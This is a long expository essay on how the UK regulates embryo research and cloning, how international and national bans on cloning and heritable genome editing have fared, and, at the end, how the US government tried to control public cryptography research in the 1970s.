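The UK's *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* prohibits anyone from creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without a licence. Some activities cannot be licensed at all. The original list included placing a human embryo in an animal, replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell with another nucleus, and keeping an embryo after the primitive streak has appeared. The primitive streak is a faint line of cells that marks where the body's main axis will form. An embryo can split into twins until about that stage, so Warnock's committee treated the streak's appearance as the start of an individual's development.

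The Act treats the streak as having appeared no later than 14 days after the egg and sperm are mixed, not counting time in the freezer. This lets an inspector check compliance using the dates in a laboratory's records, even if people disagree about the streak's moral importance.

Parliament set a maximum sentence of ten years in prison for acts that no licence can authorise, and two years for unlicensed work that the HFEA could have licensed.

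### How a researcher gets a licence

A university team that wants to find out why many embryos stop growing within a week must first choose a permitted purpose for its research. The 1990 Act listed five, including better treatment for infertility and knowledge of the causes of miscarriage. According to a briefing for the UK Parliament, regulations added three more in January 2001: knowledge of embryo development, knowledge of serious disease, and the use of that knowledge to develop treatments. Together, these additions allowed stem cell research.

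The team then needs approval from an independent research ethics committee before it can apply, as HFEA's *Applying for a research licence* explains. At this stage, HFEA staff discuss the project with the team and advise it on what the Licence Committee will expect. The HFEA also asks outside scientists to review the proposal. The Act forbids the HFEA to grant a licence unless it is satisfied that the research needs human embryos, so it must refuse if mouse embryos or existing cell lines would answer the question.

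Inspectors visit a laboratory before the HFEA grants or renews its licence, and the Licence Committee considers their findings when it decides, according to the HFEA's *How we regulate*. The HFEA depends less on scientists' goodwill than most review bodies in American pathogen research do. By law, people who work with embryos or fund such work can't make up a majority of its members or chair it.

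Each project has a named "person responsible" with a legal duty to supervise it. Under HFEA's *Standard Licence Conditions* (2022), the team may work only on the premises named in the licence and under that person's supervision. Inspectors may enter at any reasonable time, examine equipment and records, and watch the work. If they ask for information in writing, the centre has 28 days to provide it. Researchers must also have the donors' written consent and report on the embryos they use. Once a project has taken an embryo, the Act reserves it for research, so researchers can't later give it to a patient.

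If a laboratory breaks the rules, the HFEA can add conditions to its licence, suspend it or revoke it. Prosecution in England and Wales requires the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

He Jiankui would have found this system harder to deceive than the one in Shenzhen. A forged ethics form would have been only one of several documents, and the HFEA would have talked to him, consulted other scientists and inspected his laboratory before he could begin. But inspectors only visit places they know about, so someone who worked in secret, with a cooperative doctor and a private source of eggs, might escape notice until a patient or colleague talked.

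### The gap that Dolly exposed

Parliament tried to outlaw cloning in 1990 by banning the replacement of the nucleus of an embryo's cell, as Progress Educational Trust's *Never mind the law on cloning* explains. But the scientists who cloned Dolly put a nucleus into an egg, which is not an embryo, so the ban did not literally apply to their technique.

A second problem was that the Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete". In cloning by somatic cell nuclear transfer, no sperm fertilises the egg. If this meant that a cloned embryo was not an "embryo" under the Act, anyone could create one without a licence and keep it for as long as they could.

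The government's lawyers advised in 1997 that the courts would look to the Act's purpose and treat cloned embryos as covered. Ministers relied on this advice when they added the new research purposes in 2001. They promised a separate law against reproductive cloning but did not hurry to introduce it. Other lawyers disagreed. Baroness Knight, a Conservative peer, later named several who had warned that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, including a former attorney general and a professor of law who sat on the HFEA.

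### The Quintavalle case

The challenge came from the ProLife Alliance, which campaigned for "absolute respect for innocent human life" and opposed cloning for any purpose. One of its campaigners, Bruno Quintavalle, asked the High Court to rule that the Act did not cover cloned embryos. If he won, cloning would be legal and unregulated, but Parliament would then have to pass a new law, which might be stricter. He also argued that if the Act did cover cloned embryos, the old ban on replacing a nucleus should prevent the HFEA from licensing them.

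On 15 November 2001 Mr Justice Crane agreed with Quintavalle's main argument, holding in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* that the definition of an embryo required fertilisation. He accepted that people would naturally call the product of cloning an embryo and that the government had a "powerful case", but he kept to the words of the definition. The ruling surprised the government and research bodies, Mayor reported in the *BMJ* (*UK legislation planned to outlaw human reproductive cloning*).

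Ministers appealed against the ruling but did not wait for the result before legislating. Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, had announced that he planned to clone a child, and on 25 November 2001 an American company said it had cloned human embryos. The next day Lord Hunt, a health minister, presented an emergency bill to the House of Lords, in a debate recorded in Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001). Parliament passed the bill on 29 November, two weeks after the ruling, and it became law on 4 December.

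The UK Parliament's *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* made it a crime, with a maximum of ten years in prison, to place in a woman "a human embryo which has been created otherwise than by fertilisation". The drafters deliberately avoided the word "cloning" because, as Lord Hunt explained, such terms meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science. They described the one permitted kind of embryo and banned the transfer of every other kind, so the offence also covered methods that nobody had yet invented. The 1990 ban had failed because it described only what was forbidden.

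Members of the Lords complained that they had only one day for all stages of the bill. Knight thought it absurd that Parliament should rush to stop one foreign doctor, and she listed things the bill would still allow, such as creating cloned embryos or placing them in animals or artificial wombs. Another peer, worried about exports, proposed an amendment to stop British laboratories from producing cloned embryos while the appeal was pending. Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc106-30* (2001) records Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, objecting that this would also block research, and Parliament left the amendment out of the bill.

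On 18 January 2002, the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the High Court ruling Crane had made 64 days earlier, so cloned embryos needed a licence again. Dyer's *UK judges reverse decision on cloned embryos* reports that the appeal judges said they could "strain" the language of a statute if that was necessary to achieve Parliament's purpose.

The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld this result on 13 March 2003 in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle*. Lord Bingham said that a court should read a disputed provision in the context of the whole statute and the problem Parliament was trying to solve. He said old words can apply to new inventions, citing a judge who had held that a tape recording was a "document". Parliament had passed the 1990 Act to protect live human embryos outside the body, and nobody at the time was trying to distinguish between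 embryos by how they were made.

But the judges still had to explain the phrase "where fertilisation is complete". Emily Jackson, a law lecturer and member of the HFEA, discusses their reasoning in Progress Educational Trust's *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*. They held that the phrase specified when the Act began to protect an embryo and was not part of the definition of one. Unlike the Court of Appeal, they did not admit to straining the language. Jackson adds that they could hardly ask what Parliament had intended for cloned embryos, because it had never thought about them.

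The judges also rejected the fallback argument, because the ban on replacing a nucleus applied to the cells of embryos and this technique uses an egg. The government therefore benefited from a broad reading of the definition and a narrow reading of the ban. *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, an article in the same Progress Educational Trust publication, accused the judges of "retrospective clairvoyance" about what Parliament had meant. The complaint has some force. If the purpose of the Act could bring cloned embryos under the licensing rules, the ban's purpose of preventing cloning could arguably have put them beyond any licence. The judges answered that Parliament had forbidden particular techniques and left everything else to the licensing authority.

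### Licences to clone

The HFEA had said it would not license cloning for reproduction, or splitting an embryo to give a patient more embryos. But in August 2004 it gave a team in Newcastle the first British licence to create cloned embryos for stem cell research, initially for one year. In May 2005 the team announced that it had cloned a human embryo, which survived for about five days but yielded no stem cells.

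In February 2005 the HFEA licensed a second project, led by Ian Wilmut of the Roslin Institute, where Dolly was born. He planned to clone embryos from the cells of people with motor neurone disease and study how the disease develops in the resulting nerve cells. Eggs were scarce, and many laboratories soon turned to reprogrammed skin cells instead. Neither licence led to a treatment or an attempt to clone a child.

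These licences gave scientists an alternative to secrecy or emigration. They also let the HFEA see who had the skills to clone a human embryo and where they worked, which American officials couldn't do for privately funded laboratories. But every improvement in research cloning could help someone who wanted to clone a child. Knight said in 2001 that all human cloning is reproductive, because it creates a new human life whether or not anyone implants the embryo. British regulators accept the risk that research will make it easier to clone a child, and try to control that risk by keeping cloned embryos away from patients.

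Applicants could not rely on approval. In 2005 an HFEA committee refused a Newcastle project to move the nuclear material of one fertilised egg into another, a possible way to prevent inherited disease of the mitochondria, which supply the cell's energy. The committee thought the law forbade the experiment, but an appeal committee disagreed and the work went ahead. Parliament allowed clinics to use the technique, a form of heritable change, in 2015. The HFEA approved the first patients in 2018, about thirteen years after the appeal, and in July 2025 the Newcastle team reported eight births.

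### The revision of 2008

The next gap concerned embryos that were partly animal. Researchers who could not get enough human eggs proposed to put human nuclei into cow eggs. In 2007 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Fifth Report* warned that scientists could in principle do research without regulation if it fell outside the Act and other legislation. The government had planned to ban most work on part-animal embryos but changed its mind after scientists and the committee objected.

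When planning a new Act, the UK government treated two parts of the old scheme as "bedrock": the special status of the human embryo, and permission to study it within limits. Parliament passed the revision in 2008, and most of it took effect in October 2009. The revised Act defines an embryo as "a live human embryo", dropping the earlier phrase about fertilisation. It also covers an egg undergoing "any other process capable of resulting in an embryo".

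The new Act replaced the emergency law of 2001 with a broader rule. A clinic may place in a woman only a "permitted embryo", made from an egg and sperm with unaltered DNA. This bans both cloning and heritable genome editing, with a later exception for mitochondrial disease. The UK Parliament also allowed licensed laboratories to create "human admixed embryos", which combine human and animal material, and keep them for up to 14 days.

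The HFEA had licensed two such projects in January 2008, before the new Act passed and about 14 months after the teams applied. Both then struggled to win grants. Funders can still stop a licensed project by declining to fund it.

The 2008 Act also lifted a ban on altering the genes of embryos in the laboratory. This allowed the HFEA to license Kathy Niakan, at the Francis Crick Institute in London, to edit embryos in 2016 to study early development. Her team could not start until an ethics committee approved the work, and it could not implant the embryos. Almost three years later, He Jiankui announced the births of gene-edited babies in China, using the same technique on embryos that were implanted.

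### The enforcement record

The HFEA has usually had between twenty and thirty research projects and about a hundred clinics under licence at a time. No British researcher is known to have been prosecuted for cloning or for keeping an embryo past 14 days, and there is no sign that anyone has done either.

Most of the serious cases have involved treatment. In 2003 a court jailed Paul Fielding, an embryologist in Hampshire who had pretended to transfer embryos to patients. He worked in licensed clinics, and inspections had not caught him. In 2007 the HFEA obtained warrants to search the clinics of Mohamed Taranissi, a well-known London doctor, but the High Court later quashed the warrants. In 2010 a court convicted two men who had run an internet sperm service without a licence. In March 2024 the HFEA suspended a London clinic's licence because patients may have lost embryos through problems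 with freezing.

The HFEA is therefore willing to use its powers, though it does not always use them competently. These cases are weak evidence of how it would cope with a determined cloner, because it has never faced one.

### Why did the system hold?

The small size of the field helped the HFEA. Human embryo research needs trained embryologists, special equipment and embryos or eggs from patients, and nearly all of these are in or near fertility clinics that the HFEA already inspects. A clinic that helped an unlicensed cloner would risk a business that treats hundreds of people a year. No British clinic can lawfully help a cloner avoid the HFEA, whereas the American synthesis rules leave customers free to look for a less careful supplier.

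Researchers also had reason to support the system. A licence protected them from prosecution, and to some extent from public suspicion, because they could point to an authority that had examined their work. They remembered how close Parliament had come to a total ban in 1985, and by keeping to the 14-day limit they protected their permission to do everything the Act allowed. The public had reasons to trust the system too. Warnock's committee had consulted widely before Parliament voted, and the HFEA held its own consultations on cloning and admixed embryos, though it is hard to measure how much difference this made.

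But nobody can be sure how much cloning the law prevented. During the 64 days when cloned embryos needed no licence, no British laboratory is known to have created one. Nine weeks was too short to recruit egg donors and set up a project, and scientists knew that the appeal might succeed. Even so, the lack of known cases suggests that few researchers were waiting to evade the HFEA. Technical difficulty also did much to limit cloning, as the Newcastle team discovered after it had permission.

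The 14-day rule had a similar advantage for most of its history. Until 2016 hardly anyone could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for much more than a week, so the limit did not hold scientists back. That year groups in Cambridge and New York reported growing embryos for 12 or 13 days and ended their experiments because of the rule. This is better evidence of restraint, because the embryos were alive and the researchers wanted to know what would happen next. The New York group was under no equivalent federal law, so professional norms must have been part of the reason it stopped.

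### Too permissive and too slow

People who believe that an embryo has the moral status of a person object to the whole scheme, because they see a licence to create embryos and destroy them within 14 days as permission to kill. Others accept some research but doubt that the HFEA takes the embryo's special status seriously. When the HFEA consulted on changes to the law in 2023, the Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *A briefing on the HFEA consultation* (2023) noted that the consultation document contained no statement on that status and no proposals for replacing human embryos in research. This criticism is fair because the requirement that the use of embryos be necessary means little if nobody looks for alternatives. The HFEA seldom refuses research licences outright, which might mean that its standards are low or that its staff turn away weak proposals before anyone submits them.

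Scientists complain about delay and neglect. Progress Educational Trust (2023), a charity that supports embryo research and fertility patients, said in its response to the same consultation that research seemed to be "an afterthought" for the HFEA. The consultation document discussed more flexible inspections only for clinics, although research laboratories could benefit from them too. A laboratory with one small project may have to spend a lot of time following rules that Parliament wrote with commercial clinics in mind.

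The HFEA also wants changes to the law. *Modernising fertility law* (2023) cites 33 years of change in the fertility sector, public attitudes and science. Among other changes, the HFEA asked for the power to impose fines. It currently has few sanctions between adding a condition to a licence and suspending a clinic, which would harm the clinic's patients.

### The 14-day limit and embryo models in 2026

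Some researchers want to extend the limit from 14 to 28 days. Genetic Literacy Project's *IVF 14-day rule* (2021) sets out their argument that the extra two weeks would help explain why IVF fails, which it does about 70% of the time. Scientists can study tissue from terminated pregnancies, but very little of it comes from before the fourth week. Days 14 to 28, when the main organs begin to form and many pregnancies fail, are therefore hard to observe without extending the limit.

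The HFEA's members backed extending the limit to 28 days in November 2024. Opponents reply that a limit is worth little if Parliament moves it as soon as scientists can cross it. The supporters' best answer is that Warnock's committee chose a compromise, and a later Parliament can choose another after the same kind of public debate. That would still change the bargain that made embryo research acceptable in 1990, and the next request might be for longer than 28 days.

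The Act lets ministers use regulations to tighten the rules on keeping embryos, but only Parliament can relax the 14-day limit, by passing a new Act, and it has not done so. In its annual report for 2025–26, the HFEA still said that the law had "not kept pace" with science and society. On 4 June 2026 the House of Lords debated whether the law on fertility treatment was adequate, at the request of Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA. According to Mondaq's *House Of Lords Debate On Fertility Treatment Regulation*, speakers raised consent, unproven treatments and inconsistent inspections, so the 14-day limit competes for attention with many other reasons for reform.

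Embryo models may again test the definition of an embryo. Scientists make these structures from stem cells, without an egg or sperm, to imitate parts of early development. In 2024 British researchers and Progress Educational Trust published a code of practice for this work. Pharmaphorum's *UK gets guidance on synthetic human embryos for research* describes the code as an attempt to keep the work ethical and responsible. The code forbids placing a model in a womb, but it is voluntary and sets no single time limit.

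Current embryo models are probably not "embryos" in law, because none is known to be able to develop into a baby. But the Quintavalle judges cared about what an organism is rather than how it was made, so a sufficiently complete model might already need a licence. No court has decided the point. In 2008 Parliament let ministers extend the definition of an embryo through regulations when science or medicine makes that necessary or desirable, which gave them a way to avoid another such case. Ministers could use this power to bring embryo models under the HFEA without a new Act, but they would have to decide which models are close enough to an embryo to count.

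## Do legal bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing work?

Bans have probably helped to keep reputable clinics out of human cloning, but they can't be the only reason nobody has cloned a child. Most countries had no ban in the early 2000s, when several people announced they would try, so a cloner could have worked legally somewhere. Bans on heritable genome editing face a harder test, because private companies with millions of dollars are now working towards it.

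### Which countries have a ban

The United Kingdom made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, when relatively few countries had banned it. The Center for Public Integrity's *Dim chance for global cloning ban* cites a UNESCO count from the early 2000s, in which fewer than 30 of 191 states had outlawed it. *Human Cloning Policies*, an undated page from the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against cloning, gives a later figure of about 46, still less than a quarter of all countries.

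These counts leave out countries that control cloning without a statute. In *Variations and voids*, Pattinson and Caulfield (2004) surveyed thirty countries and found seven with no legislation, but warned against assuming that these had no rules. In China, for example, health ministry regulations prohibited reproductive cloning and allowed research cloning.

More countries have rules against heritable genome editing. *100+ countries have outlined legal restrictions on editing human embryos* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2021) summarises a survey of 106 countries that found relevant policies in 96. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) cites a 2020 survey in which 70 countries had clear policies against heritable editing and none allowed it. But a "policy" can be anything from a guideline without penalties, like the one He Jiankui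 ignored, to a serious criminal offence. Under Australian law (reproduced by AustLII), anyone who intentionally makes a heritable change to a human cell faces 15 years in prison, unless they hold a licence for mitochondrial donation.

The only binding international bans are European. The Council of Europe's 1997 Oviedo Convention prohibits heritable changes to the human genome, and 29 countries have ratified it, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Drawing a line* (2022). A 1998 protocol added a ban on creating a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. The protocol binds only the countries that ratify it, and neither the United Kingdom nor Germany has signed the convention itself.

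### Why the United Nations could not agree on a treaty

Almost every government opposed reproductive cloning, and in 2001 France and Germany proposed a worldwide treaty against it. But a group of countries led by Costa Rica, with American support, wanted the treaty to ban research cloning too. They objected to creating embryos in order to destroy them, and they feared that a stock of cloned embryos in laboratories would make it easier for someone to start a pregnancy. The United Kingdom, Belgium and other countries whose laws allowed research cloning refused to agree to a ban on it.

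Neither group would accept the other's treaty. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, and a year later it settled for a declaration instead of a treaty. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 states were absent, according to UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005), so fewer than half the members voted for it.

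The declaration is not binding, and its wording obscures the disagreement over research cloning. According to the United Nations press release, it asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government that opposes research cloning can read this as a total ban, while one that supports it can argue that research cloning is compatible with human dignity and therefore not covered. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee later concluded that the text allowed very different interpretations, and that the main obstacle had been the attempt to link reproductive and research cloning.

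The Council of Europe had avoided this dispute by letting each country decide what "human being" meant in the 1998 protocol. The Netherlands, for example, declared that the term covered only people who had been born, so the ban did not apply to its research on cloned embryos. A similar compromise at the United Nations might have produced a treaty against reproductive cloning, but supporters of a total ban would have had to give up their best chance of stopping research cloning.

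### The United States relies on a budget clause

The same disagreement kept the United States from passing a national ban. Members of Congress introduced the first bill in March 1997, days after the news about Dolly, and The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* records that none of the bills that followed became law. The House of Representatives voted in 2001 and again in 2003 to ban all human cloning. In the Senate, neither the supporters of a total ban nor those who wanted to protect research could get enough votes.

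Roughly fifteen states passed their own cloning laws, which differ on whether cloning is allowed for research. California allows it and bans only cloning for birth, while Michigan bans both. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, announced in 1998 that nobody could try to clone a person without its permission. It argued that the cloned cells would count as a biological product, like a vaccine or a gene therapy. Some lawyers doubted that Congress had given the FDA this power, and no court has settled the question.

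The FDA's authority is the basis of a much stronger restriction on edited embryos. Anyone who wants to test an unapproved drug or biological product on people must first apply to the FDA for an exemption from the ban on distributing it. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin. Since late 2015, Congress has attached a clause to the FDA's annual budget that blocks this process. The version for the 2026 financial year forbids the FDA to spend money even on acknowledging an application for research in which someone intentionally creates or modifies an embryo "to include a heritable genetic modification". Any such application "shall be deemed to have not been received", so the 30-day period never begins and the trial cannot legally start.

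This makes the clause more powerful than the Dickey-Wicker amendment. A privately funded laboratory doesn't need a federal grant, but it can't lawfully start a pregnancy without the FDA's permission. The clause still allows privately funded scientists to edit embryos in a laboratory. There is no outright ban on such work, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by Jewish World Review.

The clause's main weakness is that Congress has to renew it every year. It began as a line in a House spending bill that initially also required the FDA to set up a committee including religious experts (Reardon, 2015, *US Congress Moves to Block Human-Embryo Editing*). In 2019 a House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft. Darnovsky (2019), in *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, objected to the plan to remove it, and the full committee restored it a few days later.

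The clause should still apply, although the 2026 financial year has ended. A stopgap law funds the government until 11 December 2026, according to *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (Akin, 2026), and stopgap laws normally carry over the conditions of the laws they extend. The House kept the clause in the 2027 bill it passed on 4 June, according to *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026). The Senate has not passed its own bill. If Congress extends the stopgap into January, the incoming Democratic majority will have more influence over the final law.

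### China's criminal provision

A Chinese court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, a charge that would not have applied to a qualified fertility doctor who did the same thing. China closed this gap with a new article of its Criminal Law, in force since 1 March 2021. In BioEdge's translation, the article covers "the implantation of genetically edited or cloned human embryos into human or animal bodies". It also covers implanting edited or cloned animal embryos into people.

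The penalty is a fine and up to three years in prison if the circumstances are "serious", and a fine and three to seven years if they are "especially serious". The article defines neither term, so courts have a lot of discretion. He Jiankui's three-year sentence would be the maximum in the lower range. It is hard to tell whether the law has deterred anyone, because few people in China could have repeated his experiment and his disgrace was already a strong warning to them.

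### Did the bans prevent cloned babies?

The strongest rival explanation is that cloning often goes wrong. Many cloned animals die before or soon after birth, and some are abnormally large or have defective hearts and lungs. In 2018, scientists in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by Dolly's method. They had placed 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers to get two healthy infants, and had used cells from a fetus because infants cloned from adult cells soon died. Similar results in women would have meant a series of miscarriages and probably some dead or disabled children.

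Human cloning also offered little profit. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, which are cheaper and far safer, so the likely customers were a few people who insisted on a genetic link or wanted to replace a dead child. Companies clone dogs for tens of thousands of dollars each, which suggests that a low success rate needn't prevent a business when enough customers want the result and will tolerate the failures, but few would tolerate such failures in children.

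People who said they would clone a child anyway provide a partial test of the law. Clonaid, a company founded by a religious movement, set up a laboratory in West Virginia for a former state legislator who wanted to clone his dead son. FDA investigators visited in 2001. The client withdrew, and Clonaid agreed not to attempt cloning in the United States while the legal position was unclear. The FDA stopped this work in one country without going to court, although it is doubtful that Clonaid could have succeeded there.

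In December 2002 Clonaid's director, Brigitte Boisselier, announced that a cloned girl had been born, but she would not say where. She promised that independent experts would compare the DNA of mother and child. After a lawyer asked a Florida court to appoint a guardian for the baby, Boisselier said the parents were refusing the test because they feared losing the baby. The journalist arranging the test withdrew and said the story might be a hoax. Severino Antinori, whose plans had helped hurry the British ban through Parliament, and another fertility doctor, Panayiotis Zavos, also claimed to have started or attempted cloned pregnancies, but neither produced proof.

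A simple DNA comparison showing that a child was a clone would have made any of these people famous, so their failure to provide one is good evidence that they had no cloned child. But legal risk gave them a plausible excuse for not providing it, and a ban also makes evidence of real cloning harder to get, since anyone who did clone a child would have a reason to hide it.

National bans alone can't explain the absence of clones, because more than 150 countries had no ban when these people were active. Technical failure and weak demand, by contrast, applied everywhere. The bans may have mattered more for the people who could have overcome the technical problems. Shoukhrat Mitalipov's group in Oregon has been able to clone human embryos since 2013, and nobody there is known to have put one in a woman. Scientists like these have careers and licences to lose, but most had no wish to clone anyone.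 The Center for Genetics and Society lists 40 Nobel laureates who declared that "no responsible scientist supports the cloning of a human being". It also quotes the National Academy of Sciences, which thought a ban with substantial penalties would best discourage attempts in both the public and private sectors. That seems right for reputable clinics, which a rich client might otherwise have tempted, but it is less convincing for people like Boisselier, who were prepared to move abroad.

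### Companies that want to edit embryos

Heritable editing has something cloning lacked, which is investors. The two main American companies differ in where they plan to work.

Preventive, a San Francisco company, has raised about $30 million to study whether editing embryos could safely prevent serious disease. Its backers include Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Business Standard (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company has looked at places such as the United Arab Emirates because of American restrictions, and that it promises not to run human trials until it has established safety.

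Origin Genomics, in New York, says it will work only in the United States. Its founder, Cathy Tie, first launched Manhattan Project, later renamed Manhattan Genomics, which she told NPR (2025) would work "in the light, with transparency and with good intentions". That company closed within months, and she announced Origin Genomics as its successor in March 2026. The new company says it is "solely focused on research". NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a laboratory that tests gene editors on stem cells taken from donated embryos. One couple donated three embryos because the wife carries a mutation that causes bowel cancer, and they also invested in the company. Tie hopes her data will persuade Congress to drop the budget clause.

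Bootstrap Bio, in California, told investors that it might begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027. The Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies* interpreted this as a plan for pregnancies with edited embryos, but Undark (2026) reports that the company's co-founder had spoken of trials on adults. Bootstrap Bio shut down in late 2025. An article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society attributes the closures of Bootstrap Bio and Manhattan Genomics to money problems and internal conflict. The law might have made investors more reluctant, but nobody has shown that it did. Max Berry, co-founder of Nucleostream, told a meeting in California that with enough money someone could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months.

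The medical market for heritable editing is small because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have healthy children by screening their IVF embryos. Editing is essential only when every embryo would inherit the disease. A 2019 analysis of 19 disorders, cited by Undark, estimated that this applies to fewer than a dozen American births a year. Berry therefore thinks the technology's real purpose is enhancement, such as taller or more intelligent children, but Tie says she has no interest in that. If Berry is right about what customers want, demand for edited children could far exceed what demand for clones ever was, although scientists doubt that anyone can yet edit a complex trait like intelligence.

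### What a ban can do about a clinic abroad

The American rules have so far kept these companies' domestic work in the laboratory, but they have also given some of them a reason to consider working abroad. R. Alta Charo, a bioethicist and law professor, told NPR that she fears "genome-editing tourism". Mitochondrial replacement, which the budget clause also blocks, provides a precedent. In 2015, shortly before the clause took effect, John Zhang's team in New York used the technique to create an embryo and then had it implanted in Mexico, where the team expected no interference. A boy was born the next year. The FDA had not authorised the work, and in 2017 it wrote to Zhang that exporting such embryos was also unlawful and that he must stop advertising the technique. The objection to exporting embryos would not apply to a company that did all its work abroad.

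Patents might restrict such a company in countries where the FDA has no authority. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, where scientists developed the newer methods called base editing and prime editing, told Undark that its written licences prohibit any use for human germline modification. A company that broke this condition could lose its licence for all its other work. But the institute would have to enforce its patents in the country concerned, and Origin says it is developing its own editors.

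Technical problems still hold back even the people most eager to edit embryos. Editing can change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, and doctors can remove only a few cells for testing without destroying the embryo. Those cells may look perfect while others contain errors. Newer methods make fewer errors than the one He Jiankui used, so preventing heritable editing may soon depend more on the bans.

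### A ten-year moratorium

In May 2025, two scientific societies for cell and gene therapy and an industry group, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. They estimated that it would "take much more than a decade" to understand the risks, according to Undark. Their members develop treatments that change only the patient, so they also have reason to fear that another scandal could damage their field. Knoepfler (2026), in *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries*, also called for a temporary moratorium after a group at Columbia University reported progress in editing embryos.

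Tie tells critics that if a technology can be shown to be safe and would help hundreds of millions of people, "it is unethical to not pursue this research". That figure includes everyone with an inherited disease, but most of their parents could have used screening instead. Tie and Preventive both promise to wait for evidence of safety rather than commit to a date. Paula Amato, a fertility specialist who advises Preventive, said in June 2025 that the technology was three to five years from being ready, but she sees "some naiveté" in parts of the industry about how hard it is to do this properly.

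A moratorium on pregnancies would barely affect Origin today, because it is doing only laboratory research. The disagreement is about who decides when the evidence is good enough. A fixed period stops companies from judging their own safety data while investors wait for a return, but only if the companies comply, and the societies can't force them to. The length of the moratorium is also arbitrary. If the methods prove safe in five years, some couples will have to wait longer than necessary, and if they are still unsafe in 2035, people could take the end of the moratorium as permission to proceed.

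## Why did the United States government lose control of cryptography?

The American government never managed to stop academics from publishing cryptography, but for most of the 1990s it kept strong encryption out of much of the software that ordinary people used. It did this by requiring a licence to export encryption products, and it dropped most of that requirement in January 2000. By then the methods had been public for more than twenty years, programmers abroad were giving away software that used them, and American companies wanted to sell such software too.

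### What alarmed the NSA

If every two people in a group of a thousand must share a secret key to write to each other privately, the group needs 499,500 keys. With public-key cryptography they need only a thousand pairs of keys, and nobody has to deliver a secret key to anyone else. This made encryption practical between strangers, such as a shop and its customers. It also made digital signatures possible, because the holder of a private key can use it to mark a document in a way that anyone with the public key can check.

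The system published at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is called RSA, after Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. It relies on multiplying two large prime numbers being easy and recovering them from the product being hard. With the small primes 3 and 11, the public key could be their product, 33, together with the number 3. To encrypt the message 4, the sender raises it to the third power to get 64, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The private key is 7, so the recipient raises 31 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and gets back the remainder 4. Anyone can factor 33 and work out the private key, so real keys use primes of a hundred digits or more. The method itself takes only a few lines to write down, which made it very hard to keep secret once people had seen it.

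According to Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), NSA officials feared that foreign governments would adopt codes the agency could not break, or would notice weaknesses in the codes they already used. The officials also worried about American codes, because some encoding equipment from soon after the Second World War was still in service. Hellman thought the greater danger was that businesses would come to depend on computers without good encryption.

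### A warning to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society that was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that publishing such work without government approval could break arms export rules. Meyer gave only his home address, but journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. According to a declassified NSA history, he acted on his own, although the agency had been discussing the same idea internally.

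When Hellman asked for advice, Stanford's lawyer concluded that publication was legal but warned that if a court disagreed, "we can't pay your fine and we can't go to jail for you", as Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts in *Stanford Magazine*. He also advised against letting graduate students present their own papers, since the university might find it harder to justify paying students' legal bills. In October Hellman spoke for two of his students while they stood beside him on the stage. Rivest and his colleagues stopped sending out their report on RSA, which thousands of people had requested, but resumed after looking into the matter.

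The government prosecuted nobody. The letter delayed some copies of one report, brought the field a lot of publicity, and convinced many researchers that the NSA wanted to silence them. Hellman had asked the agency which topics he should avoid, but its staff had refused to tell him.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* page explains that this applies even if the inventor paid for all the work. In 1978 the Patent Office sent a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin in Milwaukee who had invented an encryption device. He faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he revealed how it worked. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle also received a secrecy order,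 which covered a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell.

Davida and Nicolai fought the orders publicly, with support from Davida's university and the press. The government withdrew Davida's order in June 1978, saying that a departmental report had already described his invention. It lifted Nicolai's order in October, and officials said issuing it had been a mistake.

The government still had 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. Most apply to inventions that the government sponsored, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which counted 49 orders on private inventors in the 2016 financial year. Companies with military contracts seldom have a reason to resist an order, but academics who want credit have a strong one, and they can avoid the procedure by publishing without applying for a patent.

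### Influence over research grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF) had helped fund early work on public-key cryptography. In the spring of 1977, two NSA officials visited the foundation to ask for more influence over such grants. John Pasta, who ran the foundation's computing division, refused to give them control. The NSF agreed to send proposals to the NSA for review, but would not accept a recommendation against funding unless the NSA gave reasons.

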